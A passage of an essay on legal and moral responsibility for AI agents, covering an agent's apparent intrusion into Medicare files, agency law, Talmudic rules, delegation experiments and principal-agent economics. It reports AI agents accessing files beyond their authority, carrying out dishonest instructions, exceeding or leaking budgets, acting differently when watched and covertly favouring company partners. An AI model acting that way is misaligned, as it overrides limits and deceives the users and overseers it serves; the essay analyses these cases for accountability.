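Repair may include fixing the software, helping investigators, and paying the victim's investigation costs. This is a real burden for a company that did nothing wrong, but it is different in kind from blame. A principal can arrange for an insurer to pay compensation, as Garcia-Godinez notes, but it could not transfer guilt to the insurer.

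The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that it would apply to a company that develops an AI model which does something harmful, if the company did not take reasonable measures to prevent the harm. The company would be punished for its own omission, not for the agent's intrusion. Taking reasonable precautions would be a defence, so the proposal largely avoids blaming companies that are not at fault. Edison points out that the government has not yet settled how much a company must have known, or how careless it must have been.

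HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but its evidence is weaker than that claim. The federal police said only that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Garcia-Godinez on blame and compensation

Garcia-Godinez also separates blame from compensation. The principal and the proxy can both be to blame for a wrongful proxy action because each intentionally contributed part of it. Who has to compensate outsiders depends on who authored the act.

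Suppose Irene's house has a dangerous balcony, and she and her agent Paul both know about it but don't tell the dentist. Garcia-Godinez would blame them both. Each would be fully to blame, just as each member of a gang that kills someone is to blame for the whole killing. If Paul justifiably knew nothing about the balcony, he would have an excuse. But Irene would still be the author of the sale as long as Paul stayed within his authority, so she would have to compensate the dentist.

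If a proxy goes beyond his authority, Garcia-Godinez counts him as the author instead. A spokesperson who negligently ignores her company's instructions must make good the damage, though the company may also be liable if it failed to supervise her. He also says a company may avoid liability if it narrowed her authority before she spoke, even if she didn't know about the change. This is harsh on people who relied on what she said. The furniture shop had to honour its clerk's discount because customers could not know about a private limit, and they are no more likely to know about a limit the shop has just introduced.

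The Medicare agent fits none of this very well, because it may be as unable as a dog to accept a proxy's role. A dog's owner owns the consequences of a bite without being its author. The same is true of an employer when a careless employee, whose contract is only to provide services, causes harm. A company may also own the consequences of its spokesperson's insults when it authorized only the announcement.

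If the AI agent is more like the dog, OpenAI is responsible for the consequences of the intrusion, however careful the company was. If the agent is a proxy that exceeded its authority, it should pay the compensation itself. It can't, so the victim would have to show that OpenAI supervised it badly. That might be easy here, because safeguards were missing and nobody noticed the intrusion for two months. It might be impossible with a more careful company, so treating AI agents as proxies could leave their victims worse off than treating them as dogs.

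Garcia-Godinez holds that no one can authorize a crime. One objection is that a mafia boss can authorize a hitman to kill a rival. Garcia-Godinez replies that this "authorization" isn't valid outside the gang. Similarly, one player in a board game might authorize another to buy a country, but neither would own it after the game.

The boss has no power to make a killing lawful, but he is no less guilty for lacking it. We have to describe his guilt as complicity, which means taking part in another person's wrong and which Garcia-Godinez treats as a different relationship from acting by proxy. Garcia-Godinez's rule doesn't exclude every wrongful act, since he allows that a state can enact an unfair law through its officials. The state has the power to make laws and can use it badly, whereas OpenAI had no power to let anyone into Medicare's files.

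### The Talmudic rule

Jewish law reached a similar rule much earlier. It generally treats a person's agent "as himself", so a man can betroth or divorce a wife through someone else. But the Talmud, in the tractate Kiddushin, holds that there is no agency for wrongdoing. If one man sends another to commit a sin, liability generally falls on the one who commits it. The reason is given as a question: if the master's words conflict with the pupil's, whose should one obey? God is the master and the human sender is the pupil, so the agent should have refused.

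Garcia-Godinez's reason is that the principal has no power to pass on, while the Talmudic reason is that the agent already has an order from a higher authority. The difference matters when the agent cannot be expected to refuse. Later commentators disagreed about whether the rule applies to an agent who doesn't know he is doing wrong.

The tractate Bava Metzia discusses an even less responsible agent, a courtyard. A person's courtyard can acquire things for him, and some rabbis treated this as a form of agency. But a thief who acquires stolen property through his courtyard is liable for it. Why doesn't the rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing protect him?

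Ravina and Rav Sama, two rabbis, gave different reasons why the rule doesn't cover a courtyard. Ravina said it applies only when the agent is himself subject to the prohibition, and Rav Sama said it applies only when the agent can choose whether to act.

For people and courtyards, the two tests usually give the same result. They could give different results for an AI agent whose user orders it to steal a file. The agent has no legal duties, so by Ravina's test the user is liable. But language models sometimes refuse such orders. If that counts as choosing, then by Rav Sama's test the user would not be liable, and the liability would fall on a program that can't bear it.

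Universitas Scholarium's *The Long Hand*, an essay by an organization building a shared workspace for AI agents, avoids this result. It argues that an agent refuses only if it recognizes a higher norm and chooses it over the sender's order, in a way that others can see as a choice. Present AI systems do not do this, it argues, so the agent is only an extension of the user's hand and its acts are entirely his. English criminal law has a comparable doctrine of innocent agency, which treats someone who gets an unwitting postman to deliver a bomb as if he had delivered it himself.

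This is the right result for a user who orders a theft, but the essay is too quick to say that responsibility always returns to the sender. According to the Mishnah, the collection of laws on which the Talmud comments, a man who sends a child with fire is exempt in a human court, though guilty in the eyes of heaven. If he gives the fire to a competent adult, the adult is liable. Under this rule, the man who sends a child is morally guilty but not legally liable, even though the child can't answer for the fire and there is no one else to blame.

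### When one party can't be blamed

If a principal and a human proxy do wrong together, we can blame both. With an AI agent, there may be nobody on the proxy's side to blame. Even so, the agent's share of the blame may not pass to the principal.

That would follow if there were a fixed amount of blame to divide among those involved, but Garcia-Godinez's gang example suggests there isn't. A man who orders a killing is fully to blame whether he sends a friend or a drone, so using an instrument without a conscience doesn't make him guiltier. Likewise, if a careless company's software behaves like a thief, the company is to blame for its carelessness, not for deliberate theft.

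So there can be a wrong for which nobody deserves the blame a human intruder would have deserved. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In the Medicare case, we can criticize OpenAI for running the agent without its usual safeguards, for not noticing and for its delay, and we can make it repair the damage. If a human researcher had broken into the portal, we could also have blamed him for deciding to go where he wasn't allowed. Here there is nobody to blame for that decision, and making OpenAI pay more would not change that.

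The loss matters more for prevention than for compensation. A human researcher may stop because he knows he might be blamed. With an AI agent, the people who build and instruct it have to provide the reason to stop, which is difficult if some of them would rather it continued.

### Hinting instead of ordering

A dishonest principal can hint at what he wants instead of ordering it, so that he can say later that he never asked for it. Henry II is supposed to have asked whether no one would rid him of a troublesome priest, and four knights then killed Thomas Becket.

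Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this with AI agents in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. In their main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and most of them were honest. Others had a machine report for them.

Participants instructed the machine in one of three ways. Some wrote rules that specified what to report for each roll, so to cheat they had to write something like "when the die shows 2, report 6". Others chose examples of honest or dishonest reporting for the machine to learn from. A third group set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and maximum profit, and left the machine to work out what to report.

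*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft on the ethics of AI agents, summarizes the results. People were more willing to bring about dishonest reports when they could choose examples or set a goal. Those who set a goal never had to write down a lie or even decide which rolls to lie about, and only a small minority of them asked for complete accuracy.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language, and gave these to human agents and language models. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more readily than the humans did. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not stop it altogether. The models are old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also only a few cents for a die roll, and people might be more careful about what they ask for when it is a serious crime.

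Even so, the two results together are worrying. A manager who hints to her accountant that profits need to look better risks him reporting her or pretending not to understand. The Talmudic rule relies on agents who, like him, may refuse. If she can instead set a program to "maximize reported profit" and it will do whatever that takes, she doesn't have to say anything incriminating and nobody is likely to refuse.

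Although she gave no order, she is to blame because she chose a goal knowing that cheating was an obvious way to reach it. She need not have authorized a particular lie. It would be different if she had asked for an honest profit report and the program had invented a sale. To tell these cases apart, we could ask whether she ruled out false entries when it would have been easy to do so. We could also ask whether she questioned the figures when they came back surprisingly high, since a principal who only hints at what she wants usually doesn't want to know how it was done.

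*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* suggests that some principals may fail to notice wrongdoing even when they aren't trying to avoid seeing it. It imagines an investor whose AI agent has learned from three years of her trades. The agent begins to exploit less-informed traders in ways that can contribute to market manipulation. Its choices are so much like hers that she sees them as her own good strategy and never thinks to check them. The draft offers this as a theory to test, not an experimental finding. If the theory is right, showing her a record of the trades may not help, because she could look at every one and still see nothing wrong. She would be less to blame than the manager, but she would still have to answer for the trades.

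There is no sign that OpenAI was hinting when it asked for statistics on skin medicines. But training can reward an agent for results, much as the profit goal did. If a model repeatedly scores better for finding an answer than for reporting that it could not, it may learn to treat a locked file as an obstacle to get around, although nobody told it to. OpenAI has not said whether this explains what happened in June. If it does, the company should answer for what it rewarded as well as what it asked.

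## AI agents bargain for buyers and sellers: the principal–agent relation

Economists have long asked how a principal can get good service from an agent who has his own interests. Researchers have begun to ask the same question about AI agents that bargain over cars, bicycles and books.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one set for a buyer and one for a seller, and the agents then bargained with those of other participants. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide. The researchers paid each person a bonus of one thousandth of their two agents' average gain. If a person's agents sold a car for $20,500 and bought one for $19,500, each agent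 would gain $2,500 and the person would earn $2.50.

The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and they depended systematically on who had written the instructions, even though everyone had the same goal and the agents had no information about their principals' personal characteristics. Those characteristics explained about 17% of the variation. Embeddings of the instructions, which represent the text as lists of numbers, explained 63%, so much of the difference seems to lie in what people wrote. The researchers call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". Some of it may be effort, since participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and some may not have worked hard for $2.50.

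Telling a negotiating agent to be tough does not necessarily make it do better. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international contest in which people refined prompts for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, although many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best.

### When one side has the better model

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave their agents standard instructions and varied the models, using nine in all. The agents bargained over real products, including electronic devices, cars and houses, but nobody's money was at stake. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget it was not to exceed. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both sides, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. When weaker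 models faced DeepSeek-R1, they paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and took in 7% to 14% less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 had against itself.

Some agents also went over the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so about 12% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Other buyer agents revealed the budget early, although they were instructed to do so only if necessary. The sellers then asked for that amount, and some buyer agents paid more than the retail price. These models are now old. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 matches or outperforms trained business students on cases from an MBA negotiation course.

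In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. Without consulting anyone, the agents advertised, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later met to hand over the goods.

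Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. But people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

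Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its sales or prices. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this result and what Imas and colleagues found. The results may differ because Claude's interviews drew similar information from everyone, whereas participants in the car experiment had to write their whole strategy themselves. The sample was also small, so Anthropic could have missed a modest effect. Better models made little difference in the car experiment, but this need not conflict with Project Deal, because neither side gains an advantage if both get a better model.

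An agent can bargain well and still fail its principal if it doesn't know what the principal wants. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books, so that the researchers could compare each agent's ranking with its principal's. The rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while random guessing would get 22 or 23 right. The agents traded well, but they often lacked information about the people they were trading for. The same thing happened in Project Deal, where an agent judged its principal's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

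### Paying for effort that nobody sees

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of delegation into three parts. The principal pays to monitor the agent. The agent pays for bonding, which guarantees to the principal that he will behave. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions are not exactly those that would serve her best.

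These costs arise because the principal and agent have different interests and the principal cannot see everything. Economists call the problem hidden information when the agent knows something relevant that she does not, such as how much a buyer would pay, and hidden action when she sees the result of his work but not how hard he tried. Bengt Holmström analysed hidden action in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979).

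Suppose Dora asks a student to sell her old bicycle. He will put up a notice for nothing, which gives her a 50% chance of a sale. If he also telephones people who might want it, the chance rises to 80%, but the calls are tedious and he would want at least $10 to make them. Dora cannot tell whether he makes them, so she offers him a bonus *b* if the bicycle sells. If he cares only about his average gain, he will make the calls when

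0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.5*b*, which means *b* ≥ 10/0.3, or about $33.

The bonus has to be much larger than $10 because he has an even chance of getting it without making any calls. If he dislikes risk, it may have to be larger still, since he could make every call and earn nothing.

If selling the bicycle is worth $60 to Dora, the calls are worth 0.3 × $60 = $18 to her, which is more than the $10 they cost him. But a $33 bonus that she pays 80% of the time costs her about $27 on average. She does better by offering nothing and hoping that the notice works, so the student never makes calls that were worth making. (In theory she could charge him a fee for the chance to earn the bonus, but few students would pay to sell someone else's bicycle.)

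Monitoring could help. If Dora can find out for $5 whether the student made the calls, she can pay him $10 for making them and still come out $3 ahead. Holmström showed that even imperfect evidence of effort, such as a phone bill, can improve the contract. The student could also leave a deposit that he loses if she catches him doing nothing.

### An agent without a wage

If Dora uses an AI agent, a $33 bonus will not make it try harder, because it has no use for the money and does not find telephone calls tedious. The closest thing to a bonus is the reward used in training, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. But the developer chose that reward long before Dora decided to sell her bicycle, and she cannot change it, so she can only choose a model and tell it what she wants.

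Imas and colleagues compare a principal's prompt to an incomplete contract, because neither can specify what to do in every situation. A human agent fills the gaps partly according to his own interests, which the principal can often guess, but a language model fills them according to what it learned in training, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers call the resulting danger "specification hazard".

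The company that runs Dora's agent still pays for the computing, so if she pays a flat monthly fee, every extra message to a buyer reduces the company's profit. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on the law of agency, gives the hypothetical example of a company that gives its less profitable customers less computing power without telling them. So the bonus calculation still applies, but to the company. If further searching cost it $10 and raised the chance of a sale from 50% to 80%, a success fee of about $33 would make the search worthwhile.

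Hidden action also remains a problem, though not because the agent is lazy. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyer agents were told to get the lowest price, but those with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of this gap may be automatic, because a buyer with a small budget can complete only cheap deals. But a user who gives her agent a generous limit may still pay more as a result, and she won't be able to tell from the receipt.

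Software makes it easier for Dora to see what her agent did, since she can read every message it sent. But to judge the messages, she would need to know what a better negotiator could have got. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares AI agents in supply-chain bargaining with the results that game theory predicts for ideal bargainers. This can show whether an agent gave value away to the other side or destroyed it by delaying. Dora can't make this comparison because it requires knowing how the bargaining problem is set up, including what each side knows, and she doesn't know what her buyer would have paid.

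Watching a few negotiations may not help the user much either. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that an agent negotiates differently when its user is present. If so, the negotiations she watches are a poor guide to the ones she doesn't.

### Serving someone and acting for her

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses both the economic theory and the law of agency to identify problems with AI agents. The two fit together well but have different uses. Dora can use the economic model to judge when a delegate is likely to serve her, but she needs the law to determine when she has sold her bicycle.

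Whether someone is a proxy depends on authority, which the art collector's lawyer had and his friend lacked. A neighbour who wants exactly what Dora wants is not her proxy unless she authorizes him. An attorney she has authorized to sell the bicycle at any price is still her proxy when he sells it cheaply to his cousin.

Economists also apply the principal–agent model to cases where nobody acts on another's behalf. A car insurer wants its customers to drive carefully but cannot see whether they do, so it makes them pay the first few hundred dollars of any claim. In the model, the insurer is the principal and the driver is the agent, even though the driver does not act on the insurer's behalf.

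Project Deal illustrates the difference by accident. The agents bargained in all four versions of the market, but only one version counted, and the participants did not find out which until afterwards. An agent in another version might have got more for the same item, but its principal still owned the item at the end. Some of these bargains became sales because of the arrangement the employees had accepted, not because of the agents' skill. In the version that counted, one employee had told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. The purchase was hers and came out of her budget, although the only wish of hers it served was that Claude should have a present.

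The two approaches also differ over what is wrong with disloyalty. Suppose the student takes $5 from a buyer and lowers the price of Dora's bicycle by $10. She may still be better off than if she had never hired him, and an economist could treat the $10 as a residual loss that would cost too much to prevent. But the student has wronged her, and the law would make him hand over the $5. (Whether loyalty also requires the right motive is a separate dispute.)

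### Shadow principals

With an AI agent, the student's secret payment might go to a company that Dora has hardly thought about. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, uses "shadow principals" for developers, who persistently and extensively influence an agent even while it is supposed to act for its user. This influence is incomplete but hard to see. Lee argues that agency law cannot yet deal adequately with such companies and needs to adapt its existing tools. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the phrase for developers, platforms and advertisers.

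These companies are principals in the economic sense, because the agent may pursue their goals, but usually not in the legal sense. If Dora's agent buys a lamp, the developer does not own the lamp or owe the shop any money. A shadow principal can therefore influence a purchase without taking on a buyer's obligations.

The law already covers similar arrangements. When a father pays for his adult son's lawyer, American professional rules require the son's informed consent and forbid the father to interfere with the lawyer's judgement. But this protects the son because he knows who is paying, whereas a user normally cannot see the instructions a company has given her agent.

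Riedl and Desai call the danger the agentic loyalty problem. In their example of the agent that paid $450 instead of $425, the user would probably be satisfied, like the people in Project Deal who did not notice that they had the weaker model. She paid $25 more because the company wanted to reward its partner, and she can't complain because she never saw the cheaper offer.

They also describe a harder case, in which nobody takes a commission. A user asks for a phonograph for under $500, and the agent passes over the cheapest seller because another has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that the agent's training favours. The user may well share this concern, but a human agent who spent her money on his own causes without telling her would be disloyal.

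An AI agent can put a company first and still be loyal, if the company is the one it represents. OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 ranked a platform's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. One example was an assistant that declines to discuss a competitor's product. That is fine for a shop's own assistant, because the customer is the third party. *Agents Aren't Agents* makes the same point about someone who books a flight through an airline's AI agent. It becomes a problem when an assistant with such instructions offers to shop around for the customer.

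### Who could owe a duty of loyalty

Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI agents to be loyal to their users, except where loyalty would mean breaking the law. In their later article, Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification for engineers that lists harms to avoid and goals to meet. They do not want to apply it to software directly.

*Agents Aren't Agents* argues against treating AI agents as agents in law. The law of agency disciplines people who have agreed to a role and could lose money, a licence or a reputation if they abuse it. An AI agent can't make an agreement and has nothing to lose, so the threat of liability doesn't deter it. It also can't give the user undivided loyalty, because the companies that train, host and adapt the model all impose rules on it. If it ignored everyone except the user, it would become what some legal scholars call an "AI henchman",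 which carries out even illegal orders. *AI Agents are not ready* makes a similar argument and concludes that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.

Software can't owe the duty because it can't consent or be sanctioned, but this objection doesn't apply to the company that offers a shopping agent. The company can agree to terms and pay damages, whether or not the agent is only an instrument. In the same way, the law requires a butcher's scale to be accurate and can fine the butcher if it isn't.

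The point about henchmen seems weaker. A lawyer's loyalty to her client does not extend to helping him commit fraud, and we do not say that she is therefore serving two masters. A rule against forging documents limits what an agent will do for anyone, whereas an instruction to favour one seller makes it spend the user's money for somebody else's benefit. The phonograph case lies somewhere in between, but the agent could show the user both offers, explain the difference and let her choose.

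*Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for the company to be the legal agent, fully responsible for what its software does. Its example is LitAI, a hypothetical literary agency whose AI agents pitch manuscripts for new authors. If the software steers an author towards publishers that LitAI partners with, LitAI has breached an ordinary duty of loyalty and could have to give up its profits from those partnerships and compensate the author.

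LitAI could narrow this duty with a clause in its terms of service, and most authors would click "Accept". Lawmakers have prevented this in some professions by imposing duties that a contract cannot remove. California, for example, forbids licensed talent agencies from splitting their fees with the employers who hire their clients. A similar rule could ban shopping agents from taking commissions from sellers. It would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, because investigators can look for a payment. The NYU Information Law Institute's *AI and Agency Law* programme is studying how AI systems could comply with fiduciary duties where these already exist, and whether wider duties could address platforms' conflicts of interest.

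A ban on commissions would not cover a company that favours its own products, or an agent that acquired a preference in training. One high price proves little, because the same agent with the same instructions may get a different price tomorrow. But investigators can rerun a software agent's negotiation, which they could not do with a human broker's. For Project Swap, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An auditor could do the same with a shopping agent, first with the company's hidden instructions and then without them. If the average price fell from $450 to $425, the instructions would have cost the user an average of $25. The auditor would need access to those instructions, which the company may not give unless the law requires it.
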